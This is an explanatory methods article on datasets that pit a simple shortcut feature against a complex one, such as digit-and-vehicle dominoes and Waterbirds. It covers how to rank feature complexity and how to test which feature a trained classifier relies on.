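# Datasets that pit a simple shortcut against a complex signal: how to build them and read the results

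## What these datasets are and what they can show

A neural network trained on labelled examples can often get the labels right in more than one way. To find out which way a network uses, researchers build training sets in which a simple property of the input and a complex one both predict the label, then test the network on inputs where the two disagree. In the best-known case, every training image of class A contains a handwritten digit 0 and a photograph of a car, and every image of class B contains a digit 1 and a truck. A network that scores 100% on these images may have used the digit, the vehicle or both. Researchers can only tell which by testing it on images that break the pairing, such as a 0 with a truck.

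In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built this dataset from MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It is called MNIST-CIFAR, or dominoes, and *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) calls it the standard test of its kind. The two features can be combined to make four kinds of image, but the training set contains only two of them.

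| | Car (points to A) | Truck (points to B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 0 (points to A)** | Congruent: class A in training | Conflict: absent from training |
| **Digit 1 (points to B)** | Conflict: absent from training | Congruent: class B in training |

In a congruent example, both features point to the same label; in a conflict example, they point to different labels. Training fixes the answer for the two congruent combinations of digit and vehicle but not for the two conflicting ones. Even at this coarse level, four rules therefore score 100% in training: follow the digit, follow the vehicle, answer A whenever either feature points to A, or answer A only when both do. A network that answers A to a 0 with a truck may be following the digit, or it may answer A whenever either feature points there. The designer needs both kinds of conflict image to tell these rules apart, because a network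 following the digit would answer B to a 1 with a car, while one using the other rule would answer A.

In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a small vision transformer (a type of image network) trained on the digit-and-vehicle images. It scored 99.85% on ordinary test images. When they randomised the digits, which turns about half of the images into conflict examples, accuracy fell to 48.05%, roughly chance. When they randomised the photographs instead, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. The network's answers therefore depended almost entirely on the digit.

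### Why one training set leaves the choice open

A network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights and measures the loss, a number that grows as the outputs on the training examples get worse. It then computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and takes a small step the other way. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, write the step as W(t+1) = W(t) − ηG(t), where W is the weights, G the gradient and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

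The loss is computed only on training images, and none of them pairs a 0 with a truck, so it doesn't penalize either answer to such an image. Modern networks also have far more weights than they need to fit their data, so, as Vasudeva and colleagues point out, many different settings of the weights reach the lowest possible loss. Which setting training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the rule for updating them. When researchers say that a network "prefers" the digit, they mean only that the trained network's outputs follow the digit when the two features disagree.

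An ordinary test set does not reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training set and has the same gaps. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) was each enough to tell them apart. A small fully connected network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved to other positions. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account of that work, argues that there is no reason to expect the network to use position over shape or the reverse, since both are valid solutions. That seems right about the data,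 but the training procedure may still favor one, and these experiments are designed to measure that bias.

### Why ordinary datasets cannot settle it

Real photographs are hard to use for this purpose because nobody has a list of the features they contain or knows how closely each one correlates with the label. A picture of a cow contains horns, a hide, a patch of grass and particular lighting, and Geirhos and colleagues note that networks also pick up fine patterns that people can barely see. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, describe the statistics that link features to labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as "unknown and uncontrolled", and give this as their reason for working with synthetic data.

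There is also no clean way to change one feature of a photograph without changing others. Networks often fail on cows photographed away from grassland, which is good evidence that the background affects their predictions. But beach and field photographs differ in light and horizon as well as grass, and any of these could cause the drop in accuracy. Even if we knew that grass was the cause, it would be hard to judge whether a network relied on it too much. If 97% of the cows in the training set stood on grass, some reliance was reasonable, but nobody can say how much without knowing that percentage. In the digit-and-vehicle images, the designer knows both features, sets how often each agrees with the label, and can swap one half of the picture without changing the other.

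### Features and their properties

A feature is a property of the input that a calculation can extract and that helps predict the label. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) represents a feature as a function from the input to a short list of numbers. For the joined images, one function returns the digit and another returns the vehicle. "Digit" and "vehicle" are the designer's names for what the two halves contain, and the network may well compute something cruder. A handwritten 0 usually takes more ink than a 1, so a count of bright pixels in the digit half would predict the label nearly as well as recognising the digit.

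Each dataset pairs a simple feature with a complex one, ranked by a stated measure of complexity. Shah and colleagues use the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. Zhang and colleagues say that a broadly applicable measure remains elusive, so a claim that the digit is simpler than the vehicle needs to come with a stated measure.

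A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples whose label it predicts correctly on its own. In the original digit-and-vehicle data, it is 100% for both features. If the designer puts the wrong digit on 5 images in every 100, the digit's predictivity drops to 95% and the vehicle's stays at 100%.

A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract and use it, apart from how well it predicts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, introduced the term because predictivity alone did not explain which features networks used. Making the digit larger or brighter raises its availability without changing its predictivity. The rule for telling a 0 from a 1 also stays about as complex as before, so availability and simplicity need separate names, although simple features are often also available.

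Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features when complex ones would also work, and it can persist even when it lowers accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and a harder one that needed several layers. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network favoured the easy feature even when it agreed only 80% of the time.

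Whether such a preference is excessive depends on how much reliance on the digit the data justify. The usual reference is the optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Suppose the vehicle agrees with the label 90% of the time and the digit 80%, with independent errors and the two classes equally common. On a 0 with a truck, the odds are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4, in favour of the truck's class, B. The optimal classifier therefore answers B with about 69% confidence. On a 1 with a truck, both features indicate B, and its confidence rises to about 97%. The digit should therefore affect a network's confidence, but a network that answers A on images of a 0 with a truck is relying on the digit too much.

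When features vary continuously, as in the data of Hermann and colleagues, the optimal classifier's answer may also depend on the less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues define bias as the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. The optimal classifier can't serve as a reference when both features predict the label perfectly, because all four rules listed earlier then have zero error, and a network that follows only the digit makes no mistakes on the training distribution.

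### A simple feature is not always a shortcut

The shortcut feature is the one whose link with the label breaks at test time, and the core feature is the one whose link holds. The designer assigns these roles. In the digit-and-vehicle data, the digit is usually treated as the shortcut and the vehicle as the core, but nothing in the training images determines this. If the designer randomised the vehicles at test time instead of the digits, the transformer trained by Zhang and colleagues would score 99.85% on the decisive test instead of 48.05%. Its weights and simplicity bias would be the same, but the bias would no longer look like a fault.

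Published definitions of "shortcut" differ, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* states that the field has no unified one. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes tests on data like the training data but fails on systematically different data. They add that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Hermann and colleagues define it as the feature of a pair that is more available, meaning easier to use, but less predictive. They also treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous.

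*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature without reference to complexity, as one that carries information about the label beyond what the core feature gives during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition is precise, but if the vehicle already determines the label, the digit in the original dataset would not count as spurious, because it can add no information about the label. Defining the shortcut as the feature whose link to the label breaks avoids this problem and still keeps a feature's role as a shortcut separate from its complexity.

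This distinction matters because the simple feature is sometimes the one worth learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) covers both cases with images of coloured digits. The task is to say whether the digit is smaller or greater than 5, so the digit's shape is the core feature. In one scenario, colour also predicts the label and is simpler than shape but less reliable, so a bias towards simplicity does harm. In the other, small watermarks predict the label very well in training, but only for a learner that has memorised many arbitrary patterns, and they may fail in new settings. Shape is the simpler feature here, and the paper argues that the same bias keeps the network from relying on the watermarks until it has seen enough data to make them worth learning.

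So finding that a network has a strong simplicity bias does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) similarly argues that simplicity is a good assumption on average but is known to hurt in some situations, including shortcut learning.

### The parts of an experiment and the question it answers

Any experiment of this type needs two features whose ranking in complexity is known before training starts, and a rule that ties each feature to the label. In the digit-and-vehicle data, the rule always pairs 0 and car with A, and 1 and truck with B. The experiment also needs a test that separates the two features, either with conflict examples or by redrawing one feature at random. Finally, it needs controls, the most basic being a network trained with only one of the features available. This control matters because a network that doesn't use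 the vehicle might be unable to learn it. Shah and colleagues trained GoogLeNet, an image network, on the vehicles alone, and it reached 95.4%, which showed that the vehicles were learnable even though the network did not use them when the digits were present.

With these parts in place, the experiment shows only which feature a particular training procedure prefers on particular data. In the version used by Vasudeva and colleagues, the digit is 95% correlated with the label and the vehicle is fully correlated, so a network can do better by using the vehicle than by relying on the digit alone. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across the four cells of the table. Networks trained with SGD scored 0.81%, while those trained with Adam, a widely used alternative that scales the step separately for each weight, scored 14.17%. Both scores are poor, but they show that the two methods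 led to different degrees of reliance on the digit, even with the same data. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced data, the scores rose to 71.04% and 84.66% respectively, so both sets of networks had learned a good deal about the vehicles that their outputs hardly reflected.

A larger change to the procedure can change the result much more. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training in successive rounds, each avoiding the main directions in the weights used in earlier rounds. At first, replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused almost no errors, but in late rounds it caused errors on at least 60% of images because the networks had come to depend on the vehicle.

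These experiments do not by themselves show what networks do with natural data. Shah and colleagues wrote only that their conclusions "could" hold more widely, and put the word in italics. Two later results suggest that the caution was warranted. Training in rounds worked well on digits and vehicles, but in the same thesis it brought no clear gain on a larger task with ordinary photographs. Its accuracy there was 30.4%, against 29.8% for a group of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues found roughly the reverse. A training penalty that favours simpler functions raised their transformer's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs from 86.49% to 89.99%, but did not change its dependence on the digit in the joined images, where its accuracy was 47.95% with the digits randomised.

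## Establishing that one feature is simpler than the other

A network trained on the digit-and-vehicle images relies on the digit. To call this a simplicity bias, the designer needs evidence that the digit is the simpler feature, and that evidence has to be independent of which feature the network uses. If whichever feature the network relies on is counted as the simpler one, the argument is circular, and no experiment could show a network relying on the more complex feature.

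It is easy to make this comparison circular. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) compared how easily networks learn true labels and "shortcut labels". One of their datasets was Waterbirds, in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A trained network predicted "waterbird" for 93% of waterbirds on water, 47% of waterbirds on land, 24% of landbirds on water and under 1% of landbirds on land. They used the majority prediction in each group as its shortcut label, so only waterbirds on water were labelled "waterbird". The network's test predictions matched the shortcut label better than the true one, but as they acknowledge, this follows from how they found the label. They also found that the shortcut label was easier to learn by a separate measure. That result doesn't follow by definition, but it still concerns a label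 taken from the network's own predictions.

The designer should choose a measure of complexity, apply it to each feature alone, and write down the ranking before training the network on both. Choosing the measure is the hard part, because there is no agreed definition of "simple". Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists the definitions in use and finds no consensus, but adds that the measures are probably highly correlated outside carefully constructed functions. The measures may therefore agree on natural features, but the features in these datasets are carefully constructed, so the designer can't count on agreement.

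### Linear pieces and linear models

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how many linear pieces the best boundary needs. On a single coordinate, each piece is a cut. If class A lies entirely below zero and class B above it, one cut is enough. If the classes occupy k alternating intervals, as in the slab features described later, the boundary needs k − 1 cuts, so a feature with five intervals is simpler than one with seven. Noise does not change the ranking. When Shah and colleagues scattered 10% of the examples across the middle of a linear coordinate, the best possible accuracy fell to 95%, but one cut was still enough to reach it.

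This count doesn't require a network, but the designer must know the feature's geometry. Nobody knows how many linear pieces it takes to separate cars from trucks using 3,072 pixel values. A reviewer of Shah and colleagues raised this objection in 2020, noting that their paper offered no way to measure simplicity except in data where they had built it in. The reviewer also asked whether MNIST is necessarily less complex than CIFAR-10, and called the idea intuitive "but not otherwise justified".

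They replied that linear models trained on each half of the image alone reached 99.9% accuracy on the digits and 68.9% on the photographs. So a flat boundary in pixel space separates the 0s from the 1s almost perfectly but does poorly on cars and trucks. GoogLeNet's 95.4% showed that the photographs contain enough information to tell cars from trucks much more accurately, but extracting it takes nonlinear processing, and in that sense the digit is simpler.

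I think this answers the question about the two halves, but not the whole objection. The figures don't show whether the vehicles need three linear pieces or three thousand. They also don't show that counting pieces is the right way to define simplicity, which the reviewer had also doubted. The reply to that doubt was that the number of pieces determines the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class of functions can fit. This concerns the simplicity of functions, which the reviewer had asked them to distinguish from the simplicity of features. The reviewer then raised the paper's score by one point because of a different argument, about how realistic the datasets were.

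Linear accuracy is the quickest measure to compute. The designer removes one feature, fits a logistic regression to the other and tests it on held-out examples. The score is ambiguous on its own, because 80% could come from a linear feature that agrees with the label 80% of the time or from a nonlinear one that always agrees. The designer should report it beside the best accuracy that any model reached on the same feature (68.9% and 95.4% for the vehicles). Linear accuracy also can't rank two features that are both strongly nonlinear. If the label is the parity of some random bits, no single bit is correlated with it, so logistic regression scores about 50% whether the parity covers two bits or ten.

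### Depth and length set by construction

Hermann and Lampinen define a feature's difficulty by the smallest network that can extract it. Their inputs were 32-bit strings, with half the bits for the easy feature and half for the hard one. The hard feature required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Computing it takes a hidden layer, which the easy feature does not need. A designer can also hide a feature behind a chosen number of random nonlinear layers, a method called nesting that a later section describes. The number of layers is only an upper limit on the feature's difficulty, because a shallower network may be able to recover the feature.

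Depth is a coarse measure of complexity because one hidden layer, if wide enough, can compute a parity of two bits or of twenty. Paren uses the length of the bit string instead. The label depends on a hidden subset containing half of the bits, which the network has to find. There are 252 possible subsets for 10 bits and 184,756 for 20, so longer strings rank as more complex. This ranking follows from the construction and requires no training.

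A feature length that one network can learn may be too long for another. Paren trained multilayer perceptrons (plain fully connected networks) and transformers on these features. The transformers did better on noisy features but did poorly on long ones, while the perceptrons improved steadily on long features as the training set grew. The comparison is limited because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used different regularisation. Even so, the designer should check that the network under test can learn each feature alone.

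### Decoding a feature from a network

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. Hermann and Lampinen passed images through an untrained network with random weights, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a probe to predict the colour, shape or texture of the object. Each feature had seven possible values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%. Colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50, two standard image networks.

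This ranking predicted the results of training. When colour and shape both determined the label, the trained networks represented colour more strongly, and when shape and texture did, they represented shape more strongly. The probe scores came from networks that had not yet been trained on the task, so the agreement is not circular.

The scores depend on the network and the layer. On images of large letters made of small letters, probes decoded both the large and the small letter with over 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% from ResNet-50. Accuracy also fell from layer to layer in the later part of AlexNet. Which feature is easier to decode may also depend on the images. Hermann and Lampinen note that networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape, although shape was easier to decode in their own images. A designer using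 this measure should run the probes on the dataset's own images, with the same number of classes for each feature, and report the layer.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) combines probe results from every layer of a trained network. The paper starts from a limitation of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another but ignores the work needed to extract that information. An encrypted photograph contains as much information about its subject as the original, but a network without the key would struggle to use it. V-information accounts for this work by limiting the decoder to a chosen family of functions, V. It measures how much seeing the input lowers the best prediction loss that a decoder in V can reach.

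Their decoders are linear probes. For a feature z and a network with n layers, where f_ℓ(x) is the activation at layer ℓ, they define complexity as

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where I_V is the V-information and the sum runs over the layers. Suppose a network has four layers and a probe recovers 0.9 units of information about the digit at each. The digit's complexity is then 0.1. If a probe recovers nothing about the vehicle until the last layer, and 0.9 there, the vehicle's complexity is 1 − 0.9/4, or about 0.78.

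The calculation assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer instead prepares the feature for later processing, the probe recovers too little of it and the measure overstates its complexity. A worse problem arises if the designer uses a network trained on both features at once. If that network doesn't use the vehicle, probes may find little trace of it, and the vehicle will look complex for that reason. To avoid this, the designer could train the network on another task. Fel and colleagues used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Its simple features included detectors for grass and sky, and its complex ones included detectors for ears and other structured parts.

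In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input. They look for a small set of directions that determines the network's output. To test such a set, they combine the part of one input that lies along those directions with the remaining part of another input, and check whether the network's output still matches its output for the first input. They also train a second network on only the remaining part of the inputs, to confirm that this part holds useful features that the first network ignored.

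They found the directions in one of two ways, depending on how they set the starting weights. When the weights changed substantially in training, they took the main directions of the first layer's weights. When the weights barely moved, they searched for a projection of the input that was enough to give correct answers and left the rest of the input uninformative. On digit-and-vehicle images passed through a pretrained ResNet-50, the second method found two directions out of 2,048 that carried nearly all the information the network used. The network's accuracy was 99.74% on unmodified inputs, 99.45% when they swapped everything outside those two directions with another image's values, and 49.83% when they swapped only the two directions.

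This is useful evidence that the trained network relies on very little of its input, but it cannot establish beforehand which feature is simpler, because it describes the network only after training. It also does not show whether each of the two directions corresponds to the digit or the vehicle.

### Description length and speed of learning

Another approach is to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the rule that links a feature to the label. No one can compute the shortest description exactly, but prequential coding estimates its length from how quickly a network learns. Marty and colleagues imagine a sender transmitting the labels one at a time to a receiver who already has the images. After each label, both train the same network on everything sent so far and use it to predict the next one. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a correct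 label predicted with near certainty takes almost no bits and one given probability 1/2 takes one bit. The estimated length of the rule is the total number of bits sent minus the number the fully trained network would have needed for the same labels.

Retraining after every label would take far too long, so they work in blocks:

1. Make a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label, by shuffling all the others.
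2. Divide the examples into blocks of increasing size.
3. Before each block, train a new network from random weights on all earlier blocks, then add up the cost of the labels in the block.
4. Train a final network on all the examples and measure its average cost per label on new data.
5. Multiply that average by the number of examples and subtract it from the total in step 3.

The invented figures below show the calculation for 10,000 examples.

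| Block | Examples already seen | Digit: bits per label | Vehicle: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–100 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 101–1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Final network | 10,000 | 0 | 0.2 |

The digit labels take 10 + 18 + 9 = 37 bits to encode in total, and the final network needs zero bits to encode them, so the digit's description length is 37 bits. The vehicle labels take 3,331 bits. The final network would need 0.2 bits for each of the 10,000 labels, or 2,000 bits, so the vehicle's description length is 1,331 bits. On a plot of bits per label against examples seen, the description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level.

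The method works on features whose geometry is unknown, and it gives a number in bits rather than only a ranking. Marty and colleagues also use it to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another as the training set grows, which a later section covers. The method takes a lot of compute, because every point on the curve requires training a network from scratch. They therefore kept to small images and a network with two hidden layers, and averaged ten runs at each training set size up to 500 examples and three at larger sizes.

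The result also depends on the learner, since a network that starts with relevant knowledge needs fewer examples. The curve also has to flatten before the training data run out. If a network never learns a long parity, it uses one bit to encode each label throughout training, and so does the final network. The difference is then zero, which makes the hardest feature in the experiment appear to be the simplest. The designer can catch this by reporting the final loss or accuracy next to the description length.

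A version that takes less compute is to train a single-feature control for each feature and record when it reaches a fixed accuracy, such as 90%. This uses one point on the learning curve instead of the area under it. The designer must state whether "when" means the number of examples or the number of training steps, because the two can differ. Paren found that giving transformers more distinct examples for a fixed number of steps could slow their training enough to reduce final accuracy. Both controls therefore need the same number of examples, learning rate and stopping rule.

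Speed of learning can be used to measure simplicity without circularity, as long as it is measured in controls that train the network on one feature at a time. A network could learn the digit faster than the vehicle in these controls and still rely on the vehicle when it has both. But if the controls use the same architecture as the main experiment, the result shows only that this network relies on the feature it learns faster, which is a narrower claim than that networks rely on simpler features.

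### Alignment with the neural tangent kernel

Lim and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to estimate how easily features are learned, without training a separate network for each one. The kernel is a table whose entry for each pair of examples shows how strongly a small training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenvectors (eigenfunctions, when the data are continuous) are patterns of outputs across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue. For a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

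To score a feature, they write down the label, +1 or −1, that it assigns to each example. If g is this list and K the kernel, the feature's availability is

A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F),

where ‖K‖_F is the overall size of the kernel. The score is high when the feature's labels line up with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. As a check, they placed a patch in the corner of MNIST digits and enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, and its availability rose, as it should.

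Three of their other results make the measure hard to use for ranking features. First, a shortcut's measured availability rose when they increased its correlation with the true label, even though availability is meant to be separate from predictivity. This is probably because they measured it on correlated data and partly trained networks, so the kernel already reflected the link between the shortcut and the label. A designer could try to avoid this by computing the kernel at the starting weights, on images in which the two features vary independently.

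The measure also failed when the data contained more than one shortcut. Lim and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a network from random weights. Because most of the birds were landbirds, the network first learned to predict "landbird" for every image. The background had lower availability than the true label throughout training, so ranking the two by availability would have predicted that the network would rely more on the label. Instead, the final network's test predictions were closer to the background.

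Pretraining reversed the ranking. In the images, most cats were dark and most dogs were light. In a network that started from random weights, the shortcut label, based on colour, had higher availability than the true label both early and late in training. In a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the true label had higher availability throughout, and the predictions followed the animal more than the colour. Both networks were trained on the same images, so availability depended on what the network had already learned as well as on the features.

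Some of the measured differences were also small. On Waterbirds, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the shortcut label's advantage was 0.0153 over five runs, with a reported spread of 0.045. If that spread is printed correctly, the result does not show a difference. The advantage on coloured digits was much clearer, at 0.0977 with a spread of 0.0129.

### When the measures disagree

If the pixels in the digit half of every joined image are rearranged in the same random way, a linear model will still reach 99.9%, because its weights can be rearranged to match, and the number of linear pieces stays the same. But a convolutional network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the rearrangement destroys. Fel and colleagues use pixel shuffling as an example of information that survives intact but may become harder to extract. Probes on an untrained convolutional network, or the learning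 speed of a convolutional control, could therefore rank the scrambled digit as harder than the original, perhaps even harder than the vehicle. A fully connected network's structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so it should learn the scrambled digits about as easily as the originals.

The watermarks used by Marty and colleagues show another way that measures of simplicity can conflict. Each watermark is a column of 32 black or white pixels drawn from one of two banks of random patterns. A single linear boundary can separate the banks when each has one pattern, and almost always can when each has ten, because 20 random patterns are few enough to separate in 32 dimensions. The two tasks are therefore equally simple when measured by the number of linear pieces. But the ten-pattern task should have a greater description length, because a network has to memorise 20 arbitrary patterns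 instead of 2.

None of these measures is simply wrong, but they measure different things. A designer who tries several and reports only the one that fits the result makes the argument circular again. At least one reported measure should not depend on the network under test. For synthetic coordinates, that can be the number of linear pieces or the length of the parity. For images, it can be a linear model's accuracy on the raw pixels of each feature, reported with the best accuracy any model reached on that feature.

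Measures that use the network under test are still worth adding because they can help explain why it relied on one feature rather than the other. If they contradict the independent measure, the claim has to be narrower. Suppose a convolutional network classifies by the vehicle when the digits are scrambled, and probes had found the vehicle easier to decode. This would be evidence that the network relies on features it can easily extract, and against a general tendency to rely on features that a linear model can separate.

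## Designing the test that reveals the preferred feature

After ranking the features, it is best to choose a test for which one a trained network uses before generating any training data, because the tests need images in which the digit and the vehicle vary separately. The program that generates the data should record each example's digit, vehicle and label so that it can later combine any digit with any vehicle. Some tests also need material that the network has never seen. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested networks on digits placed over unfamiliar photographs, and had to reserve those photographs when generating the data. Choosing the test early also lets the designer write down what each result would mean before seeing any.

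### Redrawing one feature

Shah and colleagues break the link between one feature and the label and leave the other feature alone. On the digit-and-vehicle images, the steps are:

1. Take held-out test images in which both features agree with the label.
2. Give each image the digit from another test image chosen at random, but keep its photograph and its label.
3. Measure the network's accuracy on these images. This is its digit-randomised accuracy.
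4. Return to the original test images and redraw the photographs in the same way, keeping each image's digit and label.

If S is the redrawn part of the input, the S-randomised accuracy is

R_S = P(f(x̄_S, x_rest) = y),

where f is the network's answer, x_rest is the part of the input that stays with its label y, and x̄_S comes from a randomly chosen example.

With two equally common classes, a redrawn digit still agrees with the label about half the time. The randomised accuracy is therefore R = (C + K)/2, where C is the network's accuracy on congruent examples and K is its accuracy on conflict examples. A network that uses only the digit gets every congruent example right and every conflict example wrong, so it scores 50%. A network that scores 99% on congruent examples and 30% on conflict examples has a randomised accuracy of (99 + 30)/2 = 64.5%. It was wrong on 70% of the images where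 the features disagreed, even though 64.5% looks like a modest success.

With m equally common classes, a redrawn digit agrees with the label with probability 1/m, so R = C/m + (1 − 1/m)K. In a ten-class task, the same C = 99% and K = 30% give a randomised accuracy of 36.9%. Randomised accuracies therefore cannot be compared between tasks with different numbers of classes.

The designer should also count how many redrawn digits agree with the label. Zhang and colleagues' transformer scored 99.85% on ordinary images and 48.05% with the digits randomised. Solving the two-class formula for K with these figures gives an impossible conflict accuracy of −3.75%, probably because slightly fewer than half of the redrawn digits happened to agree with the label.

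### Testing only on conflict examples

A simpler way to get K is to build conflict examples directly. The designer joins held-out trucks to 0s and held-out cars to 1s, in equal numbers, and counts an answer as correct if it matches the vehicle. A network that uses only the digit scores 0%, and one that uses only the vehicle scores 100%. The table gives the expected readings for several kinds of network.

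| Network | Digits redrawn | Vehicles redrawn | Conflict examples, scored by vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the digit | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Uses only the vehicle | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Answers A if either feature points to A | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Scores 99% on congruent and 30% on conflict examples | 64.5% | 84.5% | 30% |

A model could score 50% on conflict examples by guessing or by answering A whenever either feature indicates A. The designer should therefore report accuracy separately for images where the shortcut indicates A and images where the complex signal does.

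Other papers use different names for these measurements. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) reports conflict accuracy as "minority-group accuracy", the average over groups where the usual pairing fails. Vasudeva and colleagues use a stricter measure, the lowest accuracy across the four cells. A network that answers A if either feature points to A would score 50% on conflict accuracy but 0% on this stricter measure.

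With more than two classes, a wrong answer on a conflict example no longer shows that the network followed the digit. Given a 3 joined to a photograph of a ship, the network might answer with the class paired with the digit 7, which matches neither the digit nor the photograph. The designer should therefore report how often the answer matches each feature, as well as the accuracy.

### Unchanged accuracy can hide a dependence

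A network's answer changes only when its score crosses a threshold, so a feature can affect the score without affecting accuracy. Suppose a network answers B when its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability, is positive. A digit 1 adds 4 to the logit and a 0 subtracts 4. A truck adds 1 and a car subtracts 1.

| Test images | Logits when the label is B | Logits when the label is A | Accuracy | AUC |
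|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | −5 | 100% | 1 |
| Vehicles redrawn | 5 or 3 | −5 or −3 | 100% | 1 |
| Digits redrawn | 5 or −3 | −5 or 3 | 50% | 0.83 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve". Shah and colleagues use the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of B answers that are correct) against recall (the share of B images the network labels B) as the threshold changes. The area is high when the network ranks B images above A images, whatever the threshold. If the two classes are equally common, random ranking gives an area of about 0.5.

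Redrawing the vehicles leaves accuracy and AUC unchanged even though the vehicle shifts the logits of half the images by 2, so only the logits show that the network uses it. Redrawing the digits gives 50% accuracy, the same as for a network that ignores the vehicle, but the AUC of 0.83 shows that the vehicle still affects the ranking.

Shah and colleagues therefore look at all three measures. If a network uses only the digit, redrawing the digits should bring accuracy and AUC down to 0.5 and shuffle the logits across the two classes. Redrawing the vehicles should leave accuracy, AUC and logits as they were. Their networks passed this test. (The caption of their logit plot swaps the two cases, but their text and table of expected readings agree with each other.)

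Comparing the distribution of logits over all the images in a class can miss some of a network's dependence on a feature. If brighter photographs raised the logits slightly, swapping photographs would change the logit of each image but could leave the overall distribution the same. Comparing logits image by image would detect this. The designer should also swap each truck for another truck, to see how much the logits vary when the vehicle's class stays the same. If swapping a truck for a car changes the logits no more than that, there is little sign that the network uses the vehicle's class.

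### Blanked and unfamiliar cues

Another test removes a feature altogether. The designer replaces the digit half of each test image with black pixels, keeps the photograph and the label, and measures accuracy. A network that uses only the digit should score 50%, which is chance. Unlike the network in a single-feature control, this one was trained only on images that contain a digit, so the blank half is new to it at test time.

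The score therefore depends on how the network processes a blank. In the example above, if a blank adds nothing to the logit, trucks get 1 and cars get −1, and accuracy is 100%. But a 1 usually has less ink than a 0, so the network may treat a blank like a 1 and add 4. Trucks then get 5 and cars get 3, so the network answers B to everything and its accuracy is 50%. The vehicle has the same effect on the logit in both cases. The AUC is also 1 in both, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the ranking. The designer should therefore report the AUC whenever a test blanks a feature.

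Even an AUC of 1 shows only that the network can use the vehicle when the digit is missing, but the same network follows the digit on every conflict example. Replacing the digit with grey pixels or random noise would not solve the problem, because these are also unfamiliar inputs.

Replacing a digit with another from the same test set avoids unfamiliar digits, although a 0 with a truck is still a new combination if both features were perfectly predictive in training. The designer can at least check that cutting and joining images does not itself lower accuracy, by giving each car a different 0 and each truck a different 1. Accuracy on these new congruent images should match accuracy on the originals.

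Hidayat compared familiar and unfamiliar replacements directly, using images of black digit silhouettes on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digit classes had its own set of N photographs, so a network could classify an image by recognising the background photograph (the shortcut) or by reading the digit (the core feature). One test shuffled the same photographs among the classes, and another used only photographs the network had never seen.

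With four photographs per class, an average of eight small networks scored 42.1% on shuffled backgrounds and 67.6% on unseen ones. Hidayat suggests that a familiar but misleading background may be harder to overcome than having no useful background. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because an unseen photograph both removes the shortcut and changes the kind of input.

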